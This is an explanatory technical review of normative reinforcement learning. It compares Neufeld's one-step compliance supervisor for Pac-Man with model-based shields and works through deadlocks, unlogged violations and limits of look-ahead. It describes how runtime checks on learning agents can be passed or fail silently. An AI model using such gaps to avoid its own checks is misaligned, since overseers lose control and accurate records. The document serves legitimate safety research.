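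A low count of eaten ghosts shows that an agent complied with a norm, but not that it behaved ethically. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) complain that research on moral agents trained by reinforcement learning often lacks clear criteria for calling their behaviour moral. They distinguish doing the right thing from responding fittingly to a situation. For example, someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes has not responded to the reason that matters. The safe agent is arguably similar, since it spares scared ghosts only because it can't tell them from dangerous ones. Neufeld says explicitly that the aim was not to build an ethical agent.

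### Comparison with an agent trained not to eat ghosts

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues introduced the idea of a Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), with a conference version titled *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). Their agent learned the constraint from examples rather than from a written rule. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what rewards would explain observed behaviour.

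Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred examples from people but generated them with a program. They trained a demonstrator with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, and made it take a random action 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. From 100 of its games, the algorithm inferred a set of rewards in which eating a ghost was far worse than any other event, including losing. A new agent trained on these rewards then played 100 games. On average, it ate 0.03 ghosts and scored 1,268.52 points per game.

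Neufeld and colleagues call their own results comparable. Their safe agent ate an average of 0.02 ghosts per game and their hungry agent 0.043, with scores about 50 to 60 points lower. There were too few violations to tell which approach prevents more of them. An average of 0.03 over 100 games means three ghosts, so the true rate could easily be below 0.02 or above 0.043.

The figure of 0.03 also describes only the constrained policy, which was one part of the system that Noothigattu and colleagues built. The complete system switched between this policy and another that pursued points, and a user-set weight determined how much the constraint counted. The system ate many ghosts when the weight was below about 0.215 and almost none when it was above about 0.22. At moderate weights above this level, it learned to use the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the point-seeking policy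 the rest of the time.

### Where the remaining violations came from

With the check running, the safe and hungry agents together ate 63 ghosts in 2,000 games. Neufeld examined the violation reports and concluded that all of these cases were normative deadlocks. In all but one, Pac-Man was between two scared ghosts and each way out led towards one of them. In the other, Pac-Man was in a dead end with a scared ghost at the opening.

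Part of this finding follows from how the supervisor works. It writes a report only when it finds no compliant action, so every violation with a report must be a deadlock. Neufeld's claim that the reports account for all 63 ghosts is more informative, but Neufeld does not give the number of reports for comparison.

Neufeld and colleagues also offer a proof that the vegan game has no other kind of deadlock. For a deadlock, the norms must exclude even Stop, which they do only if a scared ghost is right next to Pac-Man and could step onto him. The proof considers how many directions the walls leave open:

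- **No direction:** The maze has no cell with walls on all four sides.
- **One direction:** Pac-Man is in a dead end. A scared ghost in the neighbouring cell excludes both moving and stopping, so one ghost is enough.
- **Two directions:** Pac-Man is in a corridor or at a corner. A deadlock needs a ghost on each side. One of them must be next to Pac-Man, to exclude stopping, and the other can be up to two cells away.
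- **Three or four directions:** There are only two ghosts, so at least one direction remains free.

The last step assumes that each ghost excludes at most one direction. But under the range rules, a ghost diagonal to Pac-Man can exclude two, as the ghost at (3,4) did in the example worked by hand. Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction at (2,3), with a wall to the east and the other three directions open. A scared ghost at (2,4) excludes going north and stopping. A second scared ghost at (1,2) is one cell away from both (1,3) and (2,2), so it excludes going west and south. Pac-Man then has no compliant action.

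This can happen only where four open cells form a square, which never occurs in corridors one cell wide. The proof therefore holds for a maze made only of such corridors, but wider areas, such as the central box where eaten ghosts return, need a further argument. Neufeld and colleagues describe no such case among the violations they recorded.

### Changing the ban

To test how the supervisor selects a lesser evil, Neufeld gave the hungry agent an "unfair vegan" set of norms. The set forbids eating either ghost but states the ban twice for the blue one.

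In 1,000 games with the preference, the agent ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 blue and 20 orange under the plain ban. The reports for the two blue ghosts show that Pac-Man was in a dead end with the blue ghost at the opening. Every action there risked eating that ghost, and the agent could not eat the orange one instead.

In two other variants, breaking the ban once gave Pac-Man permission to eat more ghosts. Under the "all-or-nothing" norms, Pac-Man could eat any ghost after its first violation. Neufeld and colleagues counted 55 violations in 1,000 games and 97 eaten ghosts, 42 of them with permission. Under the "switch" norms, permission covered only ghosts of the colour Pac-Man had already eaten. They counted 57 violations and 68 eaten ghosts.

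The researchers considered these violation rates significantly higher than the rate under the plain ban, which led to 43 violations. They suggested that the points for the additional ghosts had influenced the agent's learning, so that it reached more positions where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. That may be right, but a difference of 12 or 14 between batches of this size could easily be due to chance.

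The "vegetarian" norms protect only the blue ghost, so they test whether the check still allows permitted behaviour. The hungry agent ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games. It ate 0.79 orange ghosts per game, nearly as many as the 0.87 it ate without the check. It won 89.3 per cent of its games, with an average score of 1,343.8.

Neufeld then added a duty to eat the orange ghost whenever it was close, and ranked this duty above the ban. The dissertation presents the result as a successful resolution of conflicting norms, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports only 0.034 orange ghosts eaten per game, far fewer than when eating them was merely permitted. Yet the average score barely changed, at 1,343.5, when losing the bonuses for orange ghosts should have lowered it by more than a hundred points. The figure of 0.034 also appears in the results for the unfair vegan norms, so it may be a copying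 error. Even if it is, the nearly unchanged score doesn't suggest that Pac-Man ate more orange ghosts under the duty than under the permission.

### A violation without a report

Before the 1,000-game test of vegetarian Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues ran a preliminary test of 100 games with a less trained agent. The agent ate one blue ghost. The game's results included this ghost, but the researchers found no violation report for it.

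This was the power-pellet case, in which the ghost becomes scared only after the check has run. No rule covered the move that Pac-Man made. At least one other available action would have spared the ghost, so this was not a deadlock.

The supervisor uses the same rules to filter actions and to decide when to write a report, so it neither blocks nor logs a violation that the rules don't describe. The researchers discovered this case only because the game kept its own count of eaten ghosts. Outside a game there might be no such count, and the log would be empty whether the agent had complied or had broken a norm in a way nobody had foreseen.

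In the later 1,000 games the problem did not recur. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the additional training, and note that the dead end contains no food, so a better-trained agent has no reason to go there. This explains why the dead-end deadlocks disappeared, but it explains less well why the problem did not recur at the power pellets, which the agent still ate. The basic vegetarian rules were the same in both tests, so if Pac-Man and the blue ghost had again reached a power pellet together, the check would have allowed the move.

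## Why can a series of allowed actions end in an unavoidable violation?

Online compliance checking tests only whether an action complies now, meaning that it breaks no norm in the state in which the agent takes it. It doesn't test whether the agent will be able to comply later, meaning that it will still have some way to act without breaking a norm, whatever the environment does. An agent can therefore take one allowed action after another and end up in a normative deadlock, where it cannot avoid breaking a norm.

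### A road with no legal way back

In 2022, Neufeld described a self-driving car whose planned route runs through a private road that it may not enter. The supervisor intervenes only when the car reaches that road, so the car has to turn round and find another way. This takes longer but breaks no norm. Neufeld's dissertation adds a version in which the road leading to the private road is one-way, so the car can't legally turn round either.

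The second version fits on a small map. At a junction J, the car can take a one-way road R or a long public road L. R ends at a barrier B, where the private road begins, and both routes lead to the destination D:

$$J \rightarrow R \rightarrow B \rightarrow D \qquad\qquad J \rightarrow L \rightarrow D$$

One norm forbids the car to enter the private road between B and D, and another forbids it to reverse along R. The supervisor then gives these results:

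| Place | Available actions | Actions that break a norm | What the supervisor returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | take R, take L | none | take R, take L |
| R | drive on, reverse | reverse | drive on |
| B | drive on, reverse | both | drive on, reverse (as lesser evils) |
| L | drive on | none | drive on |

Every entry in the last column is correct, but a car that takes R at J can no longer avoid a violation. The supervisor blocks the only action that would return the car to J, because reversing on R is illegal.

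At B, each action breaks one norm, so the car takes the action with the higher Q-value. A car that has learned to reach D quickly will drive through the private road, as it would have without a supervisor, so the check's only effect is a violation report.

The example assumes that the car can't wait at the barrier. If it could, and no norm forbade waiting, the supervisor would return "wait" as the only compliant action. The car would then break no norm, but it would stay at B forever and never reach its destination.

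The safe region is the set of states from which an agent can keep complying, whatever the environment does. On this map, it contains J, L and D, but not R or B. Taking R at J is compliant but leaves the safe region, and the check allows it, just as it allows taking L. An action can also break a norm and return the agent to the safe region, as reversing out of R does. A program can find the safe region by working backwards from deadlocks such as B, but this requires a model of where each action leads.

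*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Luxembourg, makes the same criticism of the Vienna group's supervisor. An action that passes the filter may "later lead to an unavoidable violation", depending on how the norms are written. Alcaraz finds a similar weakness in Jiminy, a program that works out an agent's permitted actions from the arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user and the manufacturer. Jiminy doesn't use the supervisor's defeasible deontic logic, so the weakness isn't limited to that logic. Both programs select the permitted actions before the agent moves and don't learn from what happens afterwards. Alcaraz bases the criticism on the programs' design and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

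### The theory describes only the present

At J, the facts in the supervisor's theory might be that the car is at a junction, that R is a one-way road and, in the later version, that the car takes R. None of them is about the barrier or the private road behind it. A faster or more powerful theorem prover wouldn't help, because no prover can derive a conclusion about B from facts and rules that don't refer to it.

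The same feature makes the supervisor easy to attach to an agent. Neufeld points out that it needs only a function that returns the labels true in the current state, not a model of the environment. It can therefore work with agents trained by Q-learning, which have no such model.

A person who knows the map can supply the missing information as a constitutive norm, by which taking R counts as entering the private road:

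$$\mathit{takeR} \rightarrow_C \mathit{enterPrivate}$$

With this rule, the supervisor removes R at the junction. The range rules in Pac-Man similarly account for the ghosts' next step. But someone has to work out the consequences by hand, and if the town later opens a side street off R, the rule will forbid a legal route.

Tracing consequences by hand soon becomes impractical when other things move too. Two ghosts that can each move in up to four directions have up to 16 combined moves per step. Over three steps, there are up to 4,096 sequences, not counting Pac-Man's own choices.

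Neufeld cites an earlier proof that an agent can sometimes comply only by changing its plans to prevent a situation from arising. Neufeld wrote extra norms to keep Pac-Man away from some risky places, but doubts that people could always design suitable ones.

### The agent learned its policy without the norms

The agent has some foresight of its own, because its Q-values include rewards many steps away. In principle, this foresight could make up for what the logical theory leaves out, but the agent learned these values from rewards alone.

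Suppose the trip from J to D takes 6 minutes by way of R and 15 minutes by way of L, and the car loses one point per minute. Without discounting, the learned values at the junction are:

$$Q(J, \mathit{takeR}) = -6 \qquad\qquad Q(J, \mathit{takeL}) = -15$$

The car takes R. The figure of −6 doesn't show that part of the trip crosses private land. It is also misleading for a car with a supervisor, because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent will follow its original policy from then on. If the supervisor later blocks a move that the policy relied on, the agent won't get the return predicted by the Q-value.

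Here the car follows its Q-values to the barrier because the illegal route is faster. Such conflicts are probably not rare, since people seldom forbid things that nobody has a reason to do. Similarly, the hungry Pac-Man agent ended up between two scared ghosts because it had learned to earn points by hunting them.

The values can also lead the car to comply. If R were usually jammed with traffic, the car would have learned to take L and would never reach the barrier. Its compliance would depend on the traffic, and a car retrained after the traffic cleared might start taking R.

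Neufeld traces the problem to the separation between supervisor and agent. Because the agent has no information about the norms, the supervisor is easy to replace, but the agent can't take the norms into account when planning or learn to avoid situations in which it cannot comply.

### Each check starts afresh

The car could repeat its mistake, because the supervisor keeps no record of earlier steps unless someone adds one. Suppose the rules made entering the private road worse than reversing, so the car backed out of R to the junction. At J, the facts and Q-values would be the same as before, so the car would take R again. Neufeld's car finds another route, but this assumes a planner that can account for the blocked road. An agent with fixed Q-values would keep driving in and backing out, breaking the one-way rule each time.

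The check also doesn't distinguish a deadlock the agent caused from one it couldn't have prevented, because the facts at B are the same whether the car chose R or started its trip at B. Neufeld raises this distinction in discussing how to penalise an agent during training. Penalising a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child would make no sense, because the conflict arose for reasons outside the parent's control. But if an agent's own earlier actions led to the conflict, a penalty for whatever it does next might teach it to avoid such situations. Neufeld leaves open how a program could tell the two cases apart.

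Some norms refer to the past, such as a rule that allows something at most once. To enforce these, the state has to contain the relevant history. The environmentally friendly merchant could take wood only while it carried none. Its state included the label *has_wood*, which became true once it picked up a piece, so the supervisor could block it from taking another. But if the merchant handed its wood over to bandits, the label would become false again and the rule would let it take more, so the rule limits what the merchant carries rather than what it takes over the whole game.

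Deadlines also need a record. If you have to return a library book by Friday, keeping it on Wednesday breaks no rule. A check can require its return on Friday only if the state includes the current day. Neufeld acknowledges that the supervisor, which uses only defeasible deontic logic, can't handle this kind of time-dependent obligation.

Even with a complete record of the past, a supervisor can allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a lorry driver may drive for at most nine hours a day and may not park on the motorway. The state includes an exact count of the hours driven. After 8 hours and 50 minutes, the lorry passes a service area, and the next one is 40 kilometres away. The supervisor allows the driver to continue because the nine-hour limit hasn't been reached. Ten minutes later, the driver must either exceed the limit or park on the motorway. The supervisor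 didn't prevent this because the theory didn't relate the remaining ten minutes to the distance to the next place to stop.

### How far ahead a check would have to look

Another invented example, this time about braking, shows why it isn't enough to extend the check by some fixed distance. A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a red light. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. With $v$ for the speed and $b$ for the braking power, the distance it needs to stop is:

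$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

Suppose the check looks 10 metres ahead and makes the car brake once the stop line is within that distance. The car brakes as hard as it can but still crosses the line at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 10} \approx 17.3$ metres per second, or about 62 kilometres per hour. For the 30 metres before it braked, the car broke no norm but could no longer avoid running the light.

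A check that looked 40 metres ahead would be just in time at this speed. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 90 metres, so the same check would again come too late. The distance needed depends on the state, so no fixed range is right for every speed.

A better rule would use the formula and make the car brake as soon as its distance to the line is no more than $v^2/2b$. The supervisor would still be checking a single moment, because it needs only the car's current speed and position. In practice, the rule would need a margin for the distance the car covers between two checks. The rule works because whoever wrote it had already worked out what follows from each speed. That takes one formula for a car approaching a line, but there is usually no such shortcut in a road network or a maze with wandering ghosts.

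### Counting violations over a whole run

To compare policies by what happens over a whole run, Neufeld defines the expected non-compliance count:

$$\mathrm{ENCC}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(1 - \mathrm{compl}_{\mathcal{N}}(s_t, \pi(s_t))\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{compl}_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a)$ is 1 if action $a$ breaks no norm in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\gamma$ is a discount factor, as in the Q-values, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. Only non-compliant steps add to the sum, and a non-compliant step at time $t$ adds $\gamma^t$.

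The result is the expected number of non-compliant steps, although Neufeld describes it as an expected count of violations. A step adds the same amount however many norms it breaks. For example, when bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous area, fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one, but each adds the same amount. The procedure for choosing a lesser evil does count how many norms an action breaks, but it considers only a single step.

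Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Action $x$ is compliant, but it leads to a violation at each of the next two steps. Action $y$ breaks a norm now, and the agent can comply from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the counts are:

$$\begin{aligned}
x&: \quad 0 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 = 1.71\\
y&: \quad 1
\end{aligned}$$

By this measure, $y$ is better. But the supervisor removes $y$ because it breaks a norm, so the agent takes $x$ and commits two violations instead of one.

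Neufeld built a map for the merchant with much the same structure and four dangerous areas. At the second area, the merchant can either go in, which will be its last violation, or go round and then have to pass through two more. A supervisor that checked each move would keep the merchant out of the second area and so send it through the other two. A merchant trained to minimise the number of non-compliant steps went into the second area. Alcaraz likewise notes that it is sometimes better to break a norm at once, because the alternative may be an unavoidable and worse violation later. However, the number of non-compliant steps doesn't measure how bad a violation is, since every such step counts the same.

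The comparison between $x$ and $y$ also depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the count for $x$ falls to $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, while $y$ still counts as 1, so the supervisor's choice becomes the better one. The two actions are equal when $\gamma$ is about 0.62. The discount factor sets how much less a later violation matters than an immediate one, and it is hard to see why running a red light in two minutes should matter less than running one now.

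Alcaraz recommends setting $\gamma$ to 1 when an agent learns to predict violations in a task that is certain to end, so that distant but inevitable violations keep their full weight. Action $x$ would then count as 2. In a task that never ends, the sum could grow without limit if $\gamma$ were 1, and Neufeld's definition requires $\gamma$ to be below 1.

The exact discount factor matters less for the car at the junction. With a factor of 0.9, taking R leads to a first violation two moves later, which adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to the count, while taking L gives a count of zero. Any discount factor above zero gives the same ranking, because L involves no violations. But if the barrier were 50 moves away, its violation would add only about 0.005, and an agent that had learned its estimates from experience might easily miss such a small difference.

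Choosing the lesser evil can also be short-sighted. Suppose the private road beyond B takes five moves to cross, each of which breaks a norm. Reversing to J takes two moves, also violations, and from there the car could continue through L. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the count is about 4.1 for crossing the private road and 1.9 for reversing. But at B the supervisor finds one violation for either action and leaves the choice to the Q-values. As Alcaraz observes, an agent trained only on rewards has never learned what further violations follow from an illegal action, so its choice in such a conflict may not be the best.

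### When one step is enough

Filtering one step at a time guarantees a run without violations if two conditions hold. The agent must have at least one compliant action in every state it can reach through compliant actions. The rules must also identify every action that breaks a norm, including actions that break one only because of what the environment does during the same step.

If both conditions hold, the supervisor has a compliant action to return in the first state. Every such action leads to a state that also has a compliant action, and so on for the rest of the run. No step breaks a norm, so the whole run complies, even if neither the policy nor the supervisor looks ahead.

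The road example does not meet the first condition, because the car has no compliant action at B. If the town built a turning place in front of the barrier, every state would have a compliant action, and the supervisor would keep the car within the law even on a badly planned route. The case in which Pac-Man and the blue ghost reached a power pellet together does not meet the second condition, because no rule covered Pac-Man's move.

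A particular agent may also be safe under weaker conditions. A car that prefers L never reaches B, so the deadlock there doesn't affect it. But that depends on the car's policy, while the two conditions protect an agent with any policy, even one that picks its moves at random.

The supervisor can't establish the first condition by itself, because it has no information about which states may follow which. Someone who knows the environment has to show that the condition holds. The easiest way is to find an action that is always available and never forbidden by any norm. In Pac-Man, waiting isn't such an action, though it often seems like one, because a scared ghost can step onto Pac-Man while he stands still.

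## What would a shield built from a model of the environment catch, and what does it require?

At junction J, the supervisor allows the car to take the one-way road R because taking it breaks no norm. A shield would block R, two moves before the violation, because a program has already used a map to work out where each road leads.

Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, programs that respond continually to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to agents that learn.

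### How a program computes a shield

The computation needs a description of the rules and a description of the environment. The rules take the form of a formula in linear temporal logic. The car must never enter the private road and never reverse on R:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{enterPrivate} \ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{reverseOnR}$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always". A program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. The automaton reads the agent's observations and actions one step at a time and moves to an error state as soon as the agent breaks a rule. The car's automaton needs only two states, "no violation yet" and "error".

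The description of the environment is a second automaton, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. For the car, it is the road map. An abstraction can be much coarser than the real environment, but it must allow everything that could happen there.

The program then combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. Each state of the game records the current state of both automata. In every round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if it reaches the error state. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, a winning strategy keeps the agent within the rules whichever allowed observations occur.

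To find the safe region, the program works backwards from the error state. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure. Let $D_0$ contain only the states in which the agent has already broken a rule, and let $\mathit{Post}(s,a)$ be the states that may follow action $a$ in state $s$. Each round adds the states from which the agent can no longer be sure of staying out of the current set:

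$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{s \mid \text{for every } a \in A(s),\ \mathit{Post}(s,a) \cap D_i \neq \emptyset\}$$

When a round adds nothing, the program stops. The remaining states form the safe region $W$, and the shield allows these actions:

$$A_{\mathit{shield}}(s) = \{a \in A(s) \mid \mathit{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W\}$$

On the road map, the computation takes three rounds:

| Round | State added | Reason |
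|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Driving on enters the private road, and reversing breaks the one-way rule |
| 2 | R | Driving on leads to B, and reversing breaks the one-way rule |
| 3 | none | At J, the car can take L |

The safe region contains J, L and D. (The car stays at D once it arrives.) At J, the shield therefore blocks R and allows L. The car takes 15 minutes instead of 6 but breaks no norm.

In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) contrast this approach with most earlier work on enforcing rules in running systems, where the enforcing program changes a system's behaviour only when it is about to violate the specification. They warn that this may be too late for a learning agent. Online compliance checking has the same weakness.

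### Looking ahead in a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the computation with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must not overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, so the automaton for the rules must track how long ago the valve last switched.

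The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the highest rate would raise the level from 94 litres to 100, which the rules forbid. Starting from 93 litres, the same inflow would raise it only to 99.

A check that looks only one second ahead would allow the agent to open the valve at 94 litres. Two seconds later, the tank might contain 98 litres. The agent would then be in a normative deadlock, because keeping the valve open could make the tank overflow and closing it would break the three-second rule.

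The shield blocks the action at 94 litres even though someone may be drawing enough water to prevent an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is no more cautious than necessary, given the abstraction. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove. They also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available if the agent starts in the safe region and the abstraction is correct.

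The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, as the supervisor does, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Replacing actions works even when the agent has a fixed policy and cannot receive a list.

### Allowing a small risk

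A worst-case shield treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. A drone under such a shield might never take off, because another aircraft could always behave erratically. A probabilistic shield instead allows actions whose risk stays below a threshold.

To compute the risk, the program needs the transition probabilities of the MDP. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation within the next $h$ moves from state $s$, if the agent acts as safely as it can, with $x_0(s) = 0$. For an action that does not itself break a norm, the risk is:

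$$\mathit{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{h-1}(s')$$

An action that breaks a norm has a risk of 1, and $x_h(s)$ is the smallest risk among the actions available in $s$.

Suppose the owner of the private road opens it to the public on 90 per cent of days, and the car finds out only at the barrier. If the road is open, the car can drive on without a violation. If it is closed, every action breaks a norm. For the car at R, reversing has a risk of 1, and driving on has this risk:

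$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$$

Taking R at the junction therefore also has a risk of 0.1, while L has a risk of 0. A shield blocks R if its risk limit is 0.05 and allows it if the limit is 0.2.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risks can add up. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent chooses at each of four steps between a safe action and one that leads to a violation with probability 0.1, which is also the overall limit. The shield allows the risky action at every step because the agent could still choose only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action all four times breaks the rule with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$, more than three times the limit.

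A shield could instead track the risks already taken and allow the risky action only once. In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues note that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They would also penalise the agent for earlier risks that turned out well.

The overview demonstrates shielding with a simulated drone that delivers packages between buildings. In each cell of the grid, the wind has a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course. The demonstration compares agents trained without a shield and with shields that tolerated a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05 over the next 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. The agents whose shields allowed some risk learned faster and earned higher rewards than both the unshielded agent and the zero-tolerance agent, which took a long way round. A moderate shield helped in this task because it kept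 the agent from wasting time on routes that would end in a crash, but it might not help where the forbidden routes contain something worth learning.

### Online shielding is a different method

Online shielding is easy to confuse with online compliance checking because of its name. Both methods run while the agent operates, but online shielding uses a model to look several steps ahead. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues developed it in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to avoid computing the risk of every action in every state beforehand.

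Their example is a service robot driving along a corridor. The robot has no decision to make until it reaches the end, so the shield uses this time to work out what could happen next. For each action the robot might choose there, the shield builds a small MDP of the next $k$ steps, including every way other robots might move in the meantime. It then computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation for each action and blocks the actions that are too risky.

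The threshold is relative to the safest action available. If the long road L were closed, a fixed threshold of 0.05 would block R and leave the car at J with no allowed action. A relative threshold would allow R, since no available action is safer. It always leaves at least one action, but that action may be very risky.

Applied to the car at J, with the private road closed for certain, the methods give these results:

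| Method | Moves considered | Allowed at J |
|---|---|---|
| Online compliance checking | 1 | R and L |
| Online shielding with $k=2$ | 2 | R and L |
| Online shielding with $k=3$ | 3 | L |
| Shield computed in advance | no limit | L |

With $k=2$, the shield considers the moves to R and B, neither of which breaks a norm, so it makes the same mistake as the supervisor. Any fixed $k$ can be too small somewhere, just as the fixed braking distance was too short at higher speeds. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking further ahead than the distance between two neighbouring decision points.

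A larger $k$ takes longer to compute, and the method is not guaranteed to finish within a set time, so it suits agents that can safely wait for an answer. The supervisor's running time, by contrast, does not grow with the number of possible futures.

### What the model costs

A shield needs a model of only the parts of the environment that are relevant to the rules. If the shield stops Pac-Man from eating ghosts, for example, its model can leave out the food pellets. Including all 97 would multiply the number of states by $2^{97}$, or more than $10^{29}$, because each pellet can be either present or eaten.

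The number of remaining states can still be large. If walls are ignored, Pac-Man and two ghosts can be arranged on 220 cells in about 10.6 million ways. The 40-frame countdown during which the ghosts stay scared raises this to more than 400 million states. The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, and each moving object multiplies that size. Könighofer and colleagues write in the overview that current methods can handle billions of states, so a Pac-Man shield may be feasible, but that real applications may need far more. Their 2022 survey also cites Giacobbe and colleagues, who built shields with a limited look-ahead for 43 safety rules in 31 Atari games.

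Such a shield would address the deadlocks between scared ghosts that the supervisor could not prevent. A worst-case shield might be too strict, because two ghosts hunting deliberately could probably corner Pac-Man in many parts of the maze. A probabilistic shield could take into account that the ghosts wander at random.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) shows that the model for a worst-case shield needs to include only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. If the only aim is to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never occur, but it must not omit any that do. Including a danger that doesn't exist makes the shield stricter than necessary. But if the map shows a turning place at B that the town has since removed, the shield will allow R and the car will end up in the deadlock.

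The guarantee of Alshiekh and colleagues depends on the same condition. In their game, the agent wins automatically as soon as the environment does something the abstraction excludes, so the shield offers no protection from that point on. A correct map would not help if the car's camera mistook R for L. Carr and colleagues address cases where the agent cannot see the whole state. Their shield tracks every state the environment might be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them.

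They also found that avoiding violations is sometimes not enough. If the car could lawfully wait at B, for example, B and R would be in the safe region, and a shield that only avoids violations would allow R. Carr and colleagues compute shields that also exclude states from which the agent cannot reach its goal. Such a shield would block R, because the car cannot lawfully reach D from there.

If the agent starts outside the safe region, the shield cannot keep it safe. A car that begins its trip at R has no safe action. In the overview, Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirements, using a fixed emergency action such as braking, or allowing only the least risky action. But the safe region can't be used to choose among the remaining violations. The supervisor is more useful here because it can still look for a less serious violation.

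Evidence is mixed on whether the shield must stay in place after training. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. The shields improved performance during learning, but in most experiments the agents trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one, probably because an agent that never makes a fatal move gets little chance to learn from one. Carr and colleagues, by contrast, phased out the shield during training and report that their agents remained safe. The tasks and training methods differed, so removing a shield without first testing the agent would be rash.

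### Recent work on uncertain models and changing goals

Probabilistic shields depend on numbers that people usually have to estimate. Suppose the car's operator has watched the private road for 20 days and found it closed once. The estimated risk is 0.05, so a shield that allows risks up to 0.05 would allow R, although the true risk in the example is 0.1.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that replaces each estimated probability with a set of plausible values and assumes the worst of them. This shield becomes less restrictive as the data improve. With one closure in 20 days, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost 0 to about 0.25, so a shield based on the upper end would block R even with a tolerance of 0.2. With 20 closures in 200 days, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.15,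 and the same shield would allow R. In the paper's experiments, agents using shields based on single estimates could violate the safety limit, while agents using the robust shield stayed within it.

Their shield also prevents risks from adding up. It gives the agent a violation budget, which is the total probability of a violation that it may still incur. In the four-step example, the budget is 0.1. If $v$ is the budget left after the agent takes the risky action and nothing goes wrong, the shield requires:

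$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times v \leq 0.1$$

So $v$ must be 0, and the agent has to act safely from then on. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows every safe policy for the uncertain model and no unsafe one. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and it still requires data from earlier runs or a simulator.

Most shields ensure that something bad never happens. The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) can also ensure that something good eventually does, such as a robot returning to its charging station. It works with a policy the agent has already learned, provided the policy assigns a probability to each action. The shield raises the probabilities of actions that lead towards the goal. A user can adjust how strongly it does this, for instance when the battery is low, and can add new goals or obstacles while the agent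 is running.

Anand and colleagues' method reduces one advantage of the supervisor, whose designers wanted to be able to change norms without retraining the agent. It also covers duties to do something eventually, such as going shopping. Neufeld's dissertation set these duties aside. However, the method still needs a map of the possible transitions, and Anand and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot in a grid.

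### Norms that temporal logic handles badly

The two rules for the car are easy to write in temporal logic. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, examines whether the same approach works for normative systems more generally.

They first prove that temporal logic cannot contain an "it is obligatory that" operator whose formulas are true of exactly the paths that comply. Suppose such a formula expresses the duty to wear a helmet while cycling. Its negation would mean that wearing a helmet is not obligatory. Nobody can violate that statement, so every path complies with it, including one on which the cyclist wears a helmet. On that path, the formula and its negation would both be true, which is impossible.

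A formula can still describe the behaviour that contains no violation. The rule "when $q$ holds, do $p$" becomes $\mathbf{G}(q \rightarrow p)$. A strong permission then has to become part of the condition. For the right turn at a red light, the result is:

$$\mathbf{G}\bigl((\mathit{red} \wedge \neg\mathit{safe}) \rightarrow \neg\mathit{right}\bigr)$$

Whoever writes the formula must include every exception, instead of adding it later as a separate rule.

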